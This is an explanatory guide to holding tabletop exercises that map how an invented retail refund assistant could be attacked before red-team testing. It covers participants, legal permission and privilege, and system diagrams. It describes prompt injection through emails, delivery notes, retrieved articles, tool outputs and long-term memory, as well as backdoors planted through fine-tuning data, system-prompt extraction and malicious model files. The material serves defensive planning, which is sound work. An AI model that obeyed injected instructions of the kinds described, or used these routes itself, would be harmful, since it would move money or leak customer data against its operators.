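# Tabletop exercises for mapping how an AI system can be attacked before red-team testing

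## What a tabletop exercise is, and why hold one before a red-team test

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants work through a scenario without touching live systems. Organisations mostly use the format to practise for emergencies. A facilitator describes a power failure or a ransomware attack, and the people who would respond explain what they would do. An organisation can also hold a tabletop exercise before it pays specialists to attack an AI system, so that the people who build, secure and answer for the system can work out how someone could attack it and decide what the specialists should try first.

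The vocabulary for tabletop exercises comes from computer security. An invented example, a retailer's AI agent called the refund assistant, helps explain it. The agent reads customer emails, searches help articles and order records, and issues refunds of up to 200 euros without human approval.

### Attack surface, attack path, threat model, red-team test

An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could influence a system or take something from it. The refund assistant's attack surface includes its inbox, which anyone with an email address can write to, as well as the help articles, the order records and the link to the payment service. A first sketch of an AI system can miss some of these points. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes a system whose model looks things up in internal or external sources, connects to other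 systems through plugins, and is fine-tuned (trained further) on data from the system's own operation. If the retailer retrains the assistant on old emails, an email that arrives today can also influence later versions of the model.

An attack path is a chain of steps from an attacker's first point of entry to a harm the organisation cares about. For example, a stranger hides an instruction in an email that the refund assistant reads. The model follows the instruction, the assistant looks up someone else's purchase, and 200 euros go to the wrong person. The first step is a prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a language model reads so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator.

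A threat model is a written account of what an organisation is protecting, from whom, and how someone could attack it. For the refund assistant, it might begin with the retailer's money and its customers' addresses as the things to protect, and a stranger who can only send email as the attacker. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a fuller example from a real exercise on an AI assistant inside a company. The assistant can read, write and send emails and see private company data. The attackers know something about how it works and plant hidden instructions. If the assistant follows these instructions, the company's finances or customer records may become public. One possible defence is to have the assistant ignore such instructions and report the attacker to human support staff.

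A red-team test is a hands-on, authorised attempt to attack a system as an adversary would. Testers send the refund assistant real emails and see whether money moves. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines AI red teaming as a third-party safety and security evaluation that forms one part of AI testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) defines it more broadly, as a critical thinking exercise that management and legal staff can join and that should start before anyone has built anything. By that definition, a tabletop exercise is already red teaming. The narrow sense is more practical, though, because an organisation has to plan and budget for discussions and hands-on attacks separately. A discussion takes some hours of staff time, while a hands-on attack needs skilled testers, written permission and a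 running system.

### From the wargame to the NIST guide

Tabletop exercises and red-team tests share an origin. Majumdar and colleagues trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, by their account, the National Security Agency began using independent evaluators to play the attacker against classified systems, and red teaming spread from there to become a standard part of computer security.

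The tabletop, meanwhile, became a tool of emergency planning. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-84, gives the standard description. It describes staff meeting in a classroom or in small groups to discuss their roles during an emergency and their responses to a particular situation. A facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions about it, and nobody deploys any equipment. A session typically lasts two to eight hours.

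The guide divides the work into four phases:

1. Design, often the longest phase. A small team settles the topic, scope, objectives and participants, and appoints a facilitator and a note-taker. Planning starts at least a month ahead, or three months for a large exercise.
2. Development. The team writes a briefing, a guide for the facilitator with the scenario and a list of questions, a shorter guide for participants, and the criteria for judging the exercise afterwards.
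3. Conduct. The facilitator walks the room through the scenario and opens the discussion with a question, and the note-taker records what comes up. A debrief follows immediately.
4. Evaluation. The notes and the debrief go into a report with recommendations, and someone updates the plan.

Grance and colleagues also warn against elaborate scenarios, because participants often spend more time picking apart a long, detailed story than meeting the exercise's objectives.

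The plan in the fourth phase is an existing document, such as a disaster recovery plan or an incident response plan, and every tabletop in the guide is held to check one. NIST's online glossary still defines a *tabletop exercise* the same way, and its entry for *tabletop materials*, which comes from a different publication, still refers to roles during an emergency.

### Rehearsing a response and mapping an attack

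The usual tabletop exercise is an incident rehearsal. The facilitator presents an attack that has already happened in the scenario, and the participants work out a better response to it. In an attack-mapping exercise, the participants have to come up with the attacks themselves, and the result is a list of ways someone could attack the system.

A rehearsal for the invented refund assistant might use a scenario set on a Monday morning, after the assistant has paid out 40,000 euros over the weekend. Participants would work out who can switch it off and who tells the customers. In a mapping session, they would look at a diagram of the assistant and work out what someone with an email address might try in order to get money that isn't theirs.

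Most published AI tabletops are rehearsals, including those CISA has held with AI companies. The trade press mostly uses "tabletop" in the same sense. IT Brew reporter Billy Hurley illustrates the format with teams explaining how they would handle a ransomware attack, and with a session at the technology company Booz Allen that simulated AI-assisted attacks. AI was the attacker's tool in that session, and participants had to work out how to respond. So a company that asks a consultant for an "AI tabletop" will probably get a rehearsal. It may well need one, but it is unlikely to come away with a list of things for testers to try.

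Attack mapping often goes by other names, which makes published examples harder to find. Security engineers hold threat-modelling workshops. *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, is part of work on wargaming that includes an exercise about a drone. The slides describe attacks that older physical systems with computer controls did not face, such as malicious prompts, poisoned training data and visual patches that cause an image classifier to make mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that teams hold a pre-mortem before development begins, imagining that the project has failed and working backwards to the causes.

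A mapping exercise can follow the NIST phases with little change, except that it has no response plan to check. It needs a description of the system instead, and a different objective. Without a clear objective, the exercise quickly becomes less useful. Brian Donohue, a security researcher whom Hurley interviewed, said that people who run a tabletop because they heard it was a good idea end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with nothing measurable at the end.

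In the NIST guide, Grance and colleagues use "test" to mean a check that equipment works as the plan assumes, for example by cutting the power to a system. They note that organisations usually hold exercises before tests, but this doesn't apply to red-team tests, so the case for mapping attacks first has to rest on other grounds.

### The case for mapping first

The simplest argument for holding a tabletop exercise first is that teams lack the money and time to test everything. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) notes that red-teaming in conventional computer security takes a lot of resources and that the range of possible weaknesses is extremely broad. Teams therefore describe specific kinds of attacker, with their goals, resources and habits, and test the weaknesses those attackers would most likely use. AI testing is expensive too. Forrester's *How To Build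 AI Red Teams That Actually Work* (2025) gives a range from 25,000 dollars for basic automated testing to 200,000 for an assessment of the full system. Forrester sells advice on buying such tests, so these figures are only a rough guide.

A second argument, which I think is stronger, is that every red-team test has a threat model, whether or not anyone wrote it down. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives them lockpicks and rope, but if it fears someone who would persuade an employee to open the vault, it gives them personnel files. Lockpicks could even spoil the second test, because they look suspicious. CSET also reviewed 23 red-teaming tools and related resources and found that particular threats were built into their designs. NVIDIA's Garak, for instance, centres on prompt injection. A retailer that runs such a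 tool on its refund assistant without further thought lets the tool's designers choose which threats to test for.

AI red teams have worked without much mapping, judging by published papers. Sinha and colleagues draw on an earlier SEI review, which most of them also worked on, of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about conventional red-teaming. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component. None reported scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software, and none reported pre-engagement, the stage at which a team and its client agree on scope and threats. The conventional papers covered the stages of an attack better, but none described exploiting an AI component.

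These counts cover published work, which may differ from what working teams do. An academic who attacks a public chatbot has no client to agree a scope with, and a company's red team may plan carefully without publishing anything about it. Still, buyers of testing should recognise the habit that Sinha and colleagues describe. Research on jailbreaks, which force a model to produce content its safety policies forbid, has been criticised for ignoring whether a web search would turn up the same content, and for pursuing small gains in attack success rate instead of asking what harm follows. Testers with the same habit could spend a week getting the refund assistant to insult customers and never find out whether it pays refunds to strangers.

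Their remedy is to write an explicit and specific threat model, keep to it closely, and rank targets by weighing the size of each risk against the likelihood that someone will exploit it. They don't say that the threat model should come from a tabletop exercise, and a single security engineer could write one. The argument for involving a group is that no one person is likely to know the refund rules, the payment service and the model equally well. That is plausible, but it is a separate claim from theirs.

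One objection, which Sinha and colleagues report, is that AI differs so much from ordinary software that the habits of conventional security would impose the wrong structure on a young field. They reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whichever part of the system that is. This seems right for a product like the refund assistant, where ordinary software controls access to the money, but it is less convincing for harms that come from the model's words alone, such as dangerous medical advice.

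A map of possible attacks can only include what its makers thought of. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that AI models routinely fail in ways people don't predict, and CSET warns that design assumptions limit which weaknesses a red team can find. Testers who keep closely to a threat model may therefore miss weaknesses, and this risk is probably greater for AI than for software that does the same thing every time. This is a reason to leave testers some hours with no assigned target, but not to skip the map. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* is a position paper that argues for mapping first, and it does not report an experiment comparing a team that had a threat model with one that did not.

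### Testing a model and testing a system

The complaint that red teams attack only the model depends on a distinction between micro-level and macro-level red teaming, which Majumdar and colleagues describe in detail. Micro-level red teaming examines the model by itself. Testers look for the limits of its abilities, odd inputs that cause unexpected behaviour, and risks that would otherwise surface only after release. Macro-level red teaming examines the system around the model through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the design stage, for example, the team asks how components might interact in unexpected ways and how someone could corrupt or intercept the data that flows between them. Wherever the AI connects to an existing system, an attacker might manipulate its inputs or capture its outputs.

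A model-level test of the invented refund assistant could give a misleading picture of the whole system's risk. The test might send the model a thousand emails with hidden instructions and count how often it obeys. If it obeys 50 of them, the harm depends on things outside the model. For example, a stranger who fools the model gains little if the payment service sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order. Now suppose the model obeys none of the emails, but the 200-euro limit applies to each refund and not to each customer. Someone with a plausible story about ten damaged parcels could then collect 2,000 euros without any prompt injection, even though the model had passed the whole test.

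Sinha and colleagues point out that secure components can combine into an insecure system, and that a system with the right controls can be secure even if some of its components aren't. The second point is important for AI because many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. A retailer that can't guarantee its model will never follow a stranger's instructions can still restrict where refunds go.

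CSET has also criticised the habit of treating prompts as the main way to attack AI. It reports that some experts see prompt hacking as closer to stress-testing software than to red-teaming in the older sense. Focusing on prompts leaves out AI systems that don't take language as input.

Model-level testing is still necessary. Majumdar and colleagues say that what a team learns about the system should set priorities for testing the model, and that what testers find in the model should prompt a new look at the system. They also concede that methods from conventional security may not transfer fully, because AI systems behave probabilistically and the behaviour of the people around them matters too. Since findings should pass in both directions, the list of attack paths from a mapping exercise goes to the testers as a draft. If they discover that the refund assistant obeys hidden instructions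 far more often when a customer writes in Polish, the team should re-examine every path on the list that begins with an email.

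## Who takes part: security, development, legal and other functions

No one person knows every part of the invented refund assistant, so the attack paths a group can find depend largely on who takes part. Ten roles are worth filling, but one person can fill more than one, as when a small company's product owner also runs operations. The facilitator shouldn't be someone who built the system.

### What each person knows

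The sponsor is the senior manager who asks for the exercise and will pay for the tests and repairs. Sponsors know which losses the company could absorb and what it plans to do next. If the retailer plans to raise the refund limit from 200 to 1,000 euros before Christmas and nobody in the room knows this, the group will dismiss attack paths that are about to become profitable.

The facilitator needs to know less about the system than anyone else, which makes it easier to ask naive questions about the gaps between departments. For example, the email team may assume that the payment team checks who receives the money, while the payment team assumes that the email team does. The note-taker needs enough technical knowledge to write down every step and assumption, because a tester can't use a note like "Attacker gets refund by email" three weeks later.

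Security staff know how people have tried to break into the company and which of its accounts are poorly protected. Someone who thinks only about the AI may start with a malicious email, while a security engineer might start with the help articles because twelve people can edit them, one of those people reuses passwords, and the assistant trusts the articles' contents.

Model developers and application developers are often different people. The model's developers know what data went into training it, which languages they checked and how it tends to fail. The application's developers know what the surrounding software does with the model's output, such as whether the refund function checks that an order belongs to the person who wrote the email. Without the application's developers, the group can't tell a real attack path from one that the software already blocks. If the retailer buys its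 model from a supplier, its own staff may not know how the model was trained, so someone should send the supplier questions in advance.

Developers can also be wrong about their own system. In *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), DLA Piper, a law firm that sells AI testing, says that data science teams often insist a change has not touched the guardrails (the controls meant to block unwanted outputs), and that tests then show it has. The note-taker should record such assurances as assumptions to test.

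Operations staff know how the live system behaves when things go wrong. They may know, for example, that the assistant repeats a refund when the payment service is slow to respond, or that nobody reads the alerts between Friday evening and Monday morning. An attacker could use either fact, and neither is likely to appear in a design document.

The product owner knows the reasons for the rules, such as why the retailer doesn't require a photograph of a damaged item for orders under 30 euros. A patient fraudster can exploit that rule by repeatedly making small false claims. Customer service staff know the stories fraudsters tell and what happens when the assistant passes a difficult case to a person. If that person reads only the assistant's summary and approves nearly everything at the end of a shift, an attacker can target them by planting a false summary.

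Lawyers and privacy staff notice harms that occur while the software works as designed. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, even though the chatbot had linked to the correct policy. A similar attack on the refund assistant would end with a promise the retailer has to honour, even if no money left the system during the attack. A privacy officer might ask whether a stranger could get the assistant to "confirm" a delivery address, which could endanger a customer hiding from a violent former partner.

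The outside domain expert brings experience of other organisations. For the refund assistant, this could be a payments-fraud specialist who knows that some customers collect a refund and then also dispute the original payment with their bank. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) gives a real example of why local knowledge matters. When testers asked a car maker's Japanese chatbot in English about legal alcohol limits, it answered from the laws of English-speaking countries. An English-speaking tester who didn't know the Japanese limit could easily have accepted the answer.

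### What to agree before testing

OWASP advises organisations to get model risk management, legal, risk and information security staff to agree on metrics, thresholds and escalation. Model risk management, a function common in banks, checks the models a business relies on. These staff need to agree because a generative model can respond differently to the same input, so a test often produces a rate instead of a pass or a fail. OWASP gives the example of a prompt that succeeds only after 15 attempts, which testers should still flag as a possible weakness.

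Suppose testers find that three in every 1,000 emails with hidden instructions make the refund assistant pay a stranger. If the attempts are independent, someone who sends 1,000 such emails has about a 95% chance of at least one payment and will collect three on average, or up to 600 euros, even though a developer might call the assistant 99.7% safe. Security staff can calculate this, but the people responsible for the money should decide whether losing 600 euros per thousand emails is tolerable. They should decide before they see the test results, because afterwards they will be under pressure to meet a launch date.

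Different harms need different thresholds. The retailer might treat one leaked address as critical but accept one rude reply from the assistant in every 10,000 emails. The OWASP guide suggests four levels of severity, from critical, which needs immediate attention, to low, which only needs tracking. It also recommends that an interdisciplinary group review the metrics and thresholds. It suggests that clear escalation to senior management might be the most important test of a mature red-teaming organisation.

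The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) lists confirming the escalation flow as step 5 of 15, before developing risk scenarios. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to OWASP's newer red-teaming manual, the manual is a draft open for public comment and includes a planning phase in which teams assemble the right mix of skills and set rules of engagement.

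### Who may decide what

The senior person who receives an escalated finding needs the power to act on it. Four decisions come up repeatedly, and the organisation should assign each to a named person before the session.

| Decision | Who takes it for the refund assistant (invented) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a risk, which means knowingly leaving it in place | The sponsor, in writing and until a set date | The loss falls on the sponsor's budget |
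| Order a fix | The product owner | The product owner sets the developers' priorities |
| Authorise a test | The head of security, once the owner of every affected system has agreed in writing | The retailer doesn't own the payment service or the model |
| Stop a launch | The head of security or the head of legal, though only the sponsor can restart it | A needless pause usually costs less than a launch with a known hole |

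In this arrangement, the product owner doesn't accept risks, because product owners usually answer for the launch date. Accepted risks have an expiry date because circumstances change. A weakness that costs 200 euros a week may be tolerable in March but not after the limit rises. The sponsor can accept only the company's own losses. If customers' addresses could leak, data protection law limits what anyone at the retailer may decide on the customers' behalf.

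### A standing group or a single meeting

A company could convene these people once, for one system, and then disband the group. This costs little and may be enough for a small firm with one modest AI product. But AI systems change, and DLA Piper reports that replacing a component model, such as the one that summarises text, can weaken filters that worked before. If the group has disbanded, nobody is responsible for noticing that its list of attack paths is out of date or for checking that the repairs were made.

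OWASP's *LLM and Generative AI Security Center of Excellence Guide* describes a standing body that brings together security, legal, data science, operations and end users. But members of such a group get used to the system and to one another, and every project has to wait for the next meeting. A reasonable compromise is a working group of four or five people from security, development, legal and risk. They keep the attack-path register (the table of attack paths, assumptions and owners) and invite the product owner, front-line staff and an outside expert for each new system. This helps bring in fresh views while keeping members who remember what the last session found.

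### Permission to attack, and the data used

The working group also prepares the legal permission for the red-team test, because testing without it can be a crime. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who obtain information by accessing a protected computer without authorisation. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence, and an EU directive of 2013 requires member states to criminalise it in all but minor cases. So the testers need a document, signed by someone with authority over the systems, that lists the systems, the dates, the permitted methods and anything off limits. The retailer can sign for its inbox and order records but not for the payment company, so the testers need that company's consent or a simulated payment service.

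The contract with the outside model supplier also matters, as interpreted under the law of whichever country it names. Its terms may forbid attempts to get round the supplier's safety measures. A thousand hostile emails sent through the supplier's servers will look like abuse, and if the supplier suspends the account, the live assistant stops working too. The retailer should ask for written consent and use a separate test account. Terms can also require red-teaming. OWASP cites Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, which requires start-ups to carry it out.

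A third difficulty is personal data, because a tester who wants realistic emails will be tempted to use last month's real ones. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the reuse of personal data for new purposes and requires organisations to use no more of it than they need. It also requires a contract with any outside firm that processes such data on the retailer's behalf. The UK's version has similar rules. Invented customers and orders avoid most of the problem and work just as well on the slides for the mapping session.

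### Privilege over the findings

A list of ways to attack a product would be useful to anyone who later sues its maker. In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to get or give legal advice. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke expect privilege under the US federal standard to cover tests that a lawyer directs in order to advise on compliance with particular laws, if the company restricts who sees the results. No court had ruled directly on AI red-teaming when they wrote. Most courts look at the primary purpose of a communication, and a lawyer's presence doesn't turn routine business work into legal advice.

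An attack-mapping exercise probably fails that test, because its main purpose is to find things for testers to attack and developers to fix. Its results also have to circulate to be useful, whereas privilege depends on limiting them to people who need them for the legal work. Eichen and colleagues point to the retailer Target, which ran two investigations after a breach of customer data, one for business purposes and one under outside lawyers. Because they were separate, the court treated the lawyers' investigation as privileged.

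The invented retailer could copy this by mapping attacks openly and asking outside lawyers to use different testers to check whether the assistant refuses refunds more often to some ethnic groups than to others. Paying for two teams makes sense only where there is a real legal question. Even then, privilege protects the report but not the underlying facts. An opponent's lawyer can ask employees under oath what they know about the system, including what they learned only from the privileged report.

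Companies can also lose privilege by accident. Showing a regulator or the public a summary may expose the documents behind it. Chatbots pose a newer risk. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, a federal judge in New York (Rakoff, 2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' preparatory work covered a criminal defendant's exchanges with a generative AI platform. DLA Piper (2026) reads the decision narrowly, as covering 31 documents that a non-lawyer made on his own initiative with a public tool that disclaimed any expectation of privacy. *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns more generally that using consumer AI tools may waive the privilege. A note-taker who pastes the session's notes into a public chatbot to tidy them up would be taking a similar risk.

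Privilege rules differ elsewhere. In EU competition investigations, the Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that privilege doesn't cover a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyers. In England and Wales, legal advice privilege usually doesn't cover a report from an outside testing firm, and litigation privilege applies only if a dispute is already reasonably in prospect. It is safest everywhere to write the register as though a judge will read it. For example, "Untested: the payment service may accept a new card" is an accurate entry, while "refunds are wide open" is careless and may be untrue.

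### Once a weakness is on record

Recording a weakness doesn't by itself make it a reportable incident. The GDPR, as adopted in 2016, gives an organisation 72 hours to notify its regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A possible way to extract addresses isn't a breach, but if someone checks the logs and finds that a stranger has already used it, the 72 hours begin. The working group should therefore know whom to call before anyone opens the logs. The regulation also requires security appropriate to the risk, and a register entry that nobody acted on for a year could be used as evidence that the organisation failed to provide it.

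In US litigation, Eichen and colleagues explain, an opponent may look for proof that a company knew about a flaw and didn't adequately address it. That gives companies a reason to avoid keeping records. Other rules give them reasons to look for flaws. Under US Justice Department guidance, which DLA Piper summarises, prosecutors should ask whether a company has assessed the risks of its technology and taken steps to reduce them. DLA Piper also reported in June 2025 that Colorado's AI Act offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through red-teaming and correct it. Colorado's legislature postponed the act later that year, so anyone hoping to rely on the defence should check the current text. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing from providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but that duty wouldn't apply to a retailer that merely buys access to such a model.

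On balance, the record is worth keeping if the company intends to act on it. Otherwise the company will still have the weakness, and an attacker could find it without the record.

### Legal red teaming

Some lawyers now write the attacks themselves. *Legal red teaming* (Blair, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that DLA Piper uses for clients. Lawyers first identify the areas of law that apply to the product and build a taxonomy of risks from them. A shopping assistant would need categories for consumer protection and product liability but probably not for insurance. The lawyers then write prompts to elicit an unlawful answer in each category, asking the same question in several ways, much as they would with a reluctant witness. They score each response from 1 (minimal risk) to 5 (critical).

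One model then generates many variations of the prompts that worked, and another, trained on the lawyers' scores and explanations, grades the replies. Lawyers check a sample of the grades and revise the scoring rules when they disagree with a grade. The most serious responses go to the developers, who add safeguards and can then repeat the test.

This method covers harm that arises when ordinary customers use the system, as well as harm from attackers. A car dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a new car for one dollar after a visitor manipulated it. New York City's chatbot answered a plainly worded question by saying that landlords could refuse tenants on rental assistance, which is unlawful. Someone mapping the refund assistant should list both kinds of harm, since harm from ordinary use is easy to forget in a session about attackers.

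The evidence that legal red teaming works comes from the firm that sells it. The 2024 paper reports that four global brands had used or were using the method. The 2025 follow-up adds a shopping assistant, chatbots for patients and doctors, and a company-wide assistant, and reports that lawyers found subtle problems better than the firm's automated methods did. It doesn't give the number of findings or compare the lawyers with testers who weren't lawyers. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming for retail companies* is marketing aimed at businesses much like the invented retailer. The method is sensible, and a company could try a small version by asking its own lawyers to write 20 questions for the assistant.

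Blair and colleagues also promote an exercise run by an outside firm as a third-party evaluation that can build trust with users. To gain that trust, a company has to publish something about the results, and it then risks losing the legal privilege it may have hired lawyers to obtain. It should decide whether it wants the trust or the privilege before signing the engagement letter.

### How these groups fail

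DLA Piper says that companies frequently leave legal testing until just before launch, and that some business teams delay it on purpose, preferring to "beg forgiveness rather than ask permission". Problems then surface when they are expensive to fix. The firm is drawing on its own experience, and law firms get more work when they are involved earlier, but its account is believable. Having a lawyer help set the scope of the mapping session would bring legal problems up while the design is still cheap to change.

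Developers may keep quiet about weaknesses when senior colleagues are present. For example, the person who knows that the refund function never checks the order number may not want to say so in front of the manager who approved it. This is an inference from how meetings usually go, not a finding about AI exercises. The sponsor can open the session, promise that nobody will suffer for naming a weakness, leave, and return for the last half hour. Participants can also write down their attack paths before anyone speaks, so that even the most junior person's ideas are recorded.

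The third failure is that everyone agrees a finding is serious but nobody is responsible for fixing it. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Before the session ends, each entry in the register should have one named owner and a deadline. If the deadline passes without a fix, the entry should go to the sponsor, who must either pay for the repair or accept the risk in writing. The owner also needs a budget for the work. DLA Piper describes leaders who ask for responsible AI without funding it, and companies where business units pay for development while legal and compliance pay for testing. The refund assistant's own budget should cover its testing and repair.

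## Preparing a map of the AI system

A mapping session starts from a description of the system written beforehand. If ten people spend the first hour working out how the refund assistant reaches the payment service, they will have less time to think about attacks. An application developer and a security engineer can usually write the description together, and the facilitator can send it out a week ahead.

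Threat modellers usually start from four questions, which Cheah (2026) sets out for executives in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did well enough. The map should answer the first question. For AI agents, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists what to record before testing: the agents and the software that coordinates them, the tools, the data sources, the trust boundaries, and every place where outside input arrives. An inventory, a data-flow diagram, a permission table and a list of assets can hold all of this.

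### The inventory

The inventory lists every part of the system that handles data or affects a decision, along with its owner, its version and the people who can change it. The invented refund assistant has eleven such parts.

| Part (invented) | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Receives customers' emails and photographs | Anyone with an email address |
| Language model | Reads each email and chooses the next step | The outside supplier |
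| Fine-tuning data | Past emails with staff decisions, for further training | The data team and, indirectly, the customers who wrote the emails |
| Attachment reader | A free downloaded model that turns photographs of receipts into text | Its publisher |
| System prompt | Gives the model the retailer's standing instructions | Four developers |
| Help articles | Explain the retailer's policies | Twelve members of staff |
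| Order records | Hold names, addresses, purchases and delivery notes | The order system, and customers who type in their own details |
| Customer notes | Serve as the assistant's long-term memory of earlier conversations | The assistant |
| Refund function | Passes refund requests to the payment service | The application's developers |
| Courier's agent | Answers questions about parcels | The courier company |
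| Approval queue | Holds refunds above 200 euros for a person to decide | Customer service staff |

The last column is often the most revealing. For instance, customers write the delivery notes in order records, so a stranger can put text there for the model to read, even though developers tend to think of these records as the retailer's own data.

### The data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram shows how information moves between the parts. Drawing styles vary, but Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, note that they all share four elements: external entities (people and systems outside the application), processes, data stores and data flows. In the refund assistant's diagram, the customer and the payment service are external entities, the refund function is a process, the order records are a data store, and arrows for the data flows connect them. One email takes this route:

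1. The email arrives in the inbox, and the attachment reader turns any photograph into text.
2. The application combines the system prompt, the email, passages from help articles, the customer's order and any earlier notes into one long text, and sends it to the supplier's model.
3. The model returns either a reply for the customer or a request to use a tool, such as looking up another order or asking the courier's agent about a parcel.
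4. The application carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends it back to the model.
5. When the model asks for a refund, the refund function passes amounts up to 200 euros to the payment service. Larger amounts go to the approval queue with a summary that the model has written.
6. The assistant replies to the customer and saves a note.

The designer then marks the trust boundaries, the places where data or instructions pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The inbox, where the public's text enters the company, is an obvious one. The model's output is easier to overlook. In step 2 the application puts the retailer's instructions and a stranger's email into the same text, and the model can't reliably distinguish those instructions from any in the email. Cheah argues that prompt injection exploits what language models are meant to do, and that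 developers are unlikely ever to prevent it completely.

The safest assumption is therefore that the model's output is only as trustworthy as the least trusted text in its input. On the refund assistant's diagram, this puts a trust boundary between the model and every tool it can use. The checks that matter are the ones the refund function makes on requests that cross this boundary.

### The permission table

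The permission table records what the assistant may read, write and trigger, and what enforces each limit.

| Resource (invented) | Read | Write | Trigger | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order records | Every customer's orders | Nothing | Nothing | The system prompt, which tells the model to open only the sender's orders |
| Help articles | All, including drafts | Nothing | Nothing | A read-only account |
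| Customer notes | Every customer's notes | Every customer's notes | Nothing directly | Nothing |
| Refund function | Past refunds | Refund requests | Payments up to 200 euros | Code checks the amount; unknown whether it adds up refunds per customer |
| Courier's agent | Parcel status | Free-text messages | Possibly redelivery to a new address | Unknown |
| Email | The inbox | Replies to any address | Nothing | The system prompt |
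| Approval queue | Staff decisions | Summaries of cases | A person's review | The reviewer |

The last column shows which limits are enforced and which are only instructions to the model. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a rule that exists only in a system prompt does not hold against injection. If such a rule is all that restricts access to orders, an attacker who fools the model can read every customer's orders. To check whether a limit is enforced, a developer can send a request straight to the tool in a test environment, bypassing the model. If the refund function pays out 250 euros when called this way, the 200-euro limit depends on the model following its instructions.

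The table also shows which permissions the assistant could do without. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving agents short-lived permissions for a single task instead of the full privileges of the person who delegated it. The application could give the refund assistant access to a customer's orders only while the assistant handles that customer's email. The paper draws on interviews and a workshop with 14 experts, and some of its authors work for firms that sell related services. But this recommendation follows a long-standing security principle, and the retailer can adopt it cheaply.

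### The list of assets

An asset is anything the retailer would mind losing or an attacker would like to have. For the refund assistant, assets include the retailer's money and its customers' addresses and purchase histories. Given the Air Canada ruling, the list should also include the retailer's ability to make promises. The key to the model supplier's account is an asset because a thief could run up a bill with it, and the logs are assets because nobody can reconstruct what happened without them.

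Each asset's entry needs a location on the diagram and a sentence on who might want the asset. The preparers shouldn't rank the assets yet, because a ranking tends to discourage people from discussing the ones at the bottom.

### Entry points that ordinary software lacks

Attackers target AI systems through their inputs, accounts and suppliers, as they do with ordinary software. AI systems also have entry points that ordinary software lacks, and the preparers should check each of these against the diagram.

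Anyone who can add examples to a model's training or fine-tuning data can influence what it learns. An attacker might make the model worse overall or plant a backdoor, which leaves its behaviour normal until a particular phrase appears. Routine testing will probably miss a backdoor because testers don't know the phrase. Fine-tuning on past customer emails is also risky because any fraudulent claims that staff approved become examples of claims to approve.

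A downloaded model is a file from an outside publisher, and some file formats can contain code that runs when software loads the model. An attacker can use such code to take over the computer without changing the model's answers. An attacker can also publish a model with altered weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) under a familiar-looking name. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts rated ways of stealing research secrets from AI companies. They considered attacks through open-source software and machine-learning components highly feasible even for amateurs. The ratings concern AI companies, but a retailer that downloads the same components is exposed to many of the same attacks.

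An attacker may get the model to reveal its system prompt and learn, for example, which claims need no photograph. An attacker who gains permission to edit the prompt can do more harm, because each change affects every conversation. The retailer should write the prompt assuming that strangers will read it, and should leave passwords out.

Retrieved documents let an attacker reach the model without prompting it directly. The attacker edits a web page or an internal article, the system later copies a passage into the model's input, and the model may follow an instruction hidden there. According to OWASP AI Exchange, ranking software can bring up unexpected passages, so the document needn't be the best match for a search. A retrieval system can also return text that the person asking has no right to see. Even if the model declines to repeat it, the text has already crossed a trust boundary.

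An attacker who influences the model can make it call a tool with harmful values, such as someone else's order number. The tool's output also becomes part of the model's input, so an attacker who controls that output can insert instructions. The tool may also have ordinary flaws unrelated to the model.

Long-term memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. An attacker gets the system to save a false statement or a hidden instruction, which the model reads days later as part of its own records. Testers who start each test with an empty memory won't find these attacks.

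Other agents add their own weaknesses to the system. If an attacker manipulates the courier's agent, its messages to the refund assistant will look like routine business messages. An agent with few permissions might also ask a more powerful one to act for it. Adding an agent to check another agent's work helps less than it seems, according to Gekker and colleagues, because agents trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes and can be manipulated by the same inputs.

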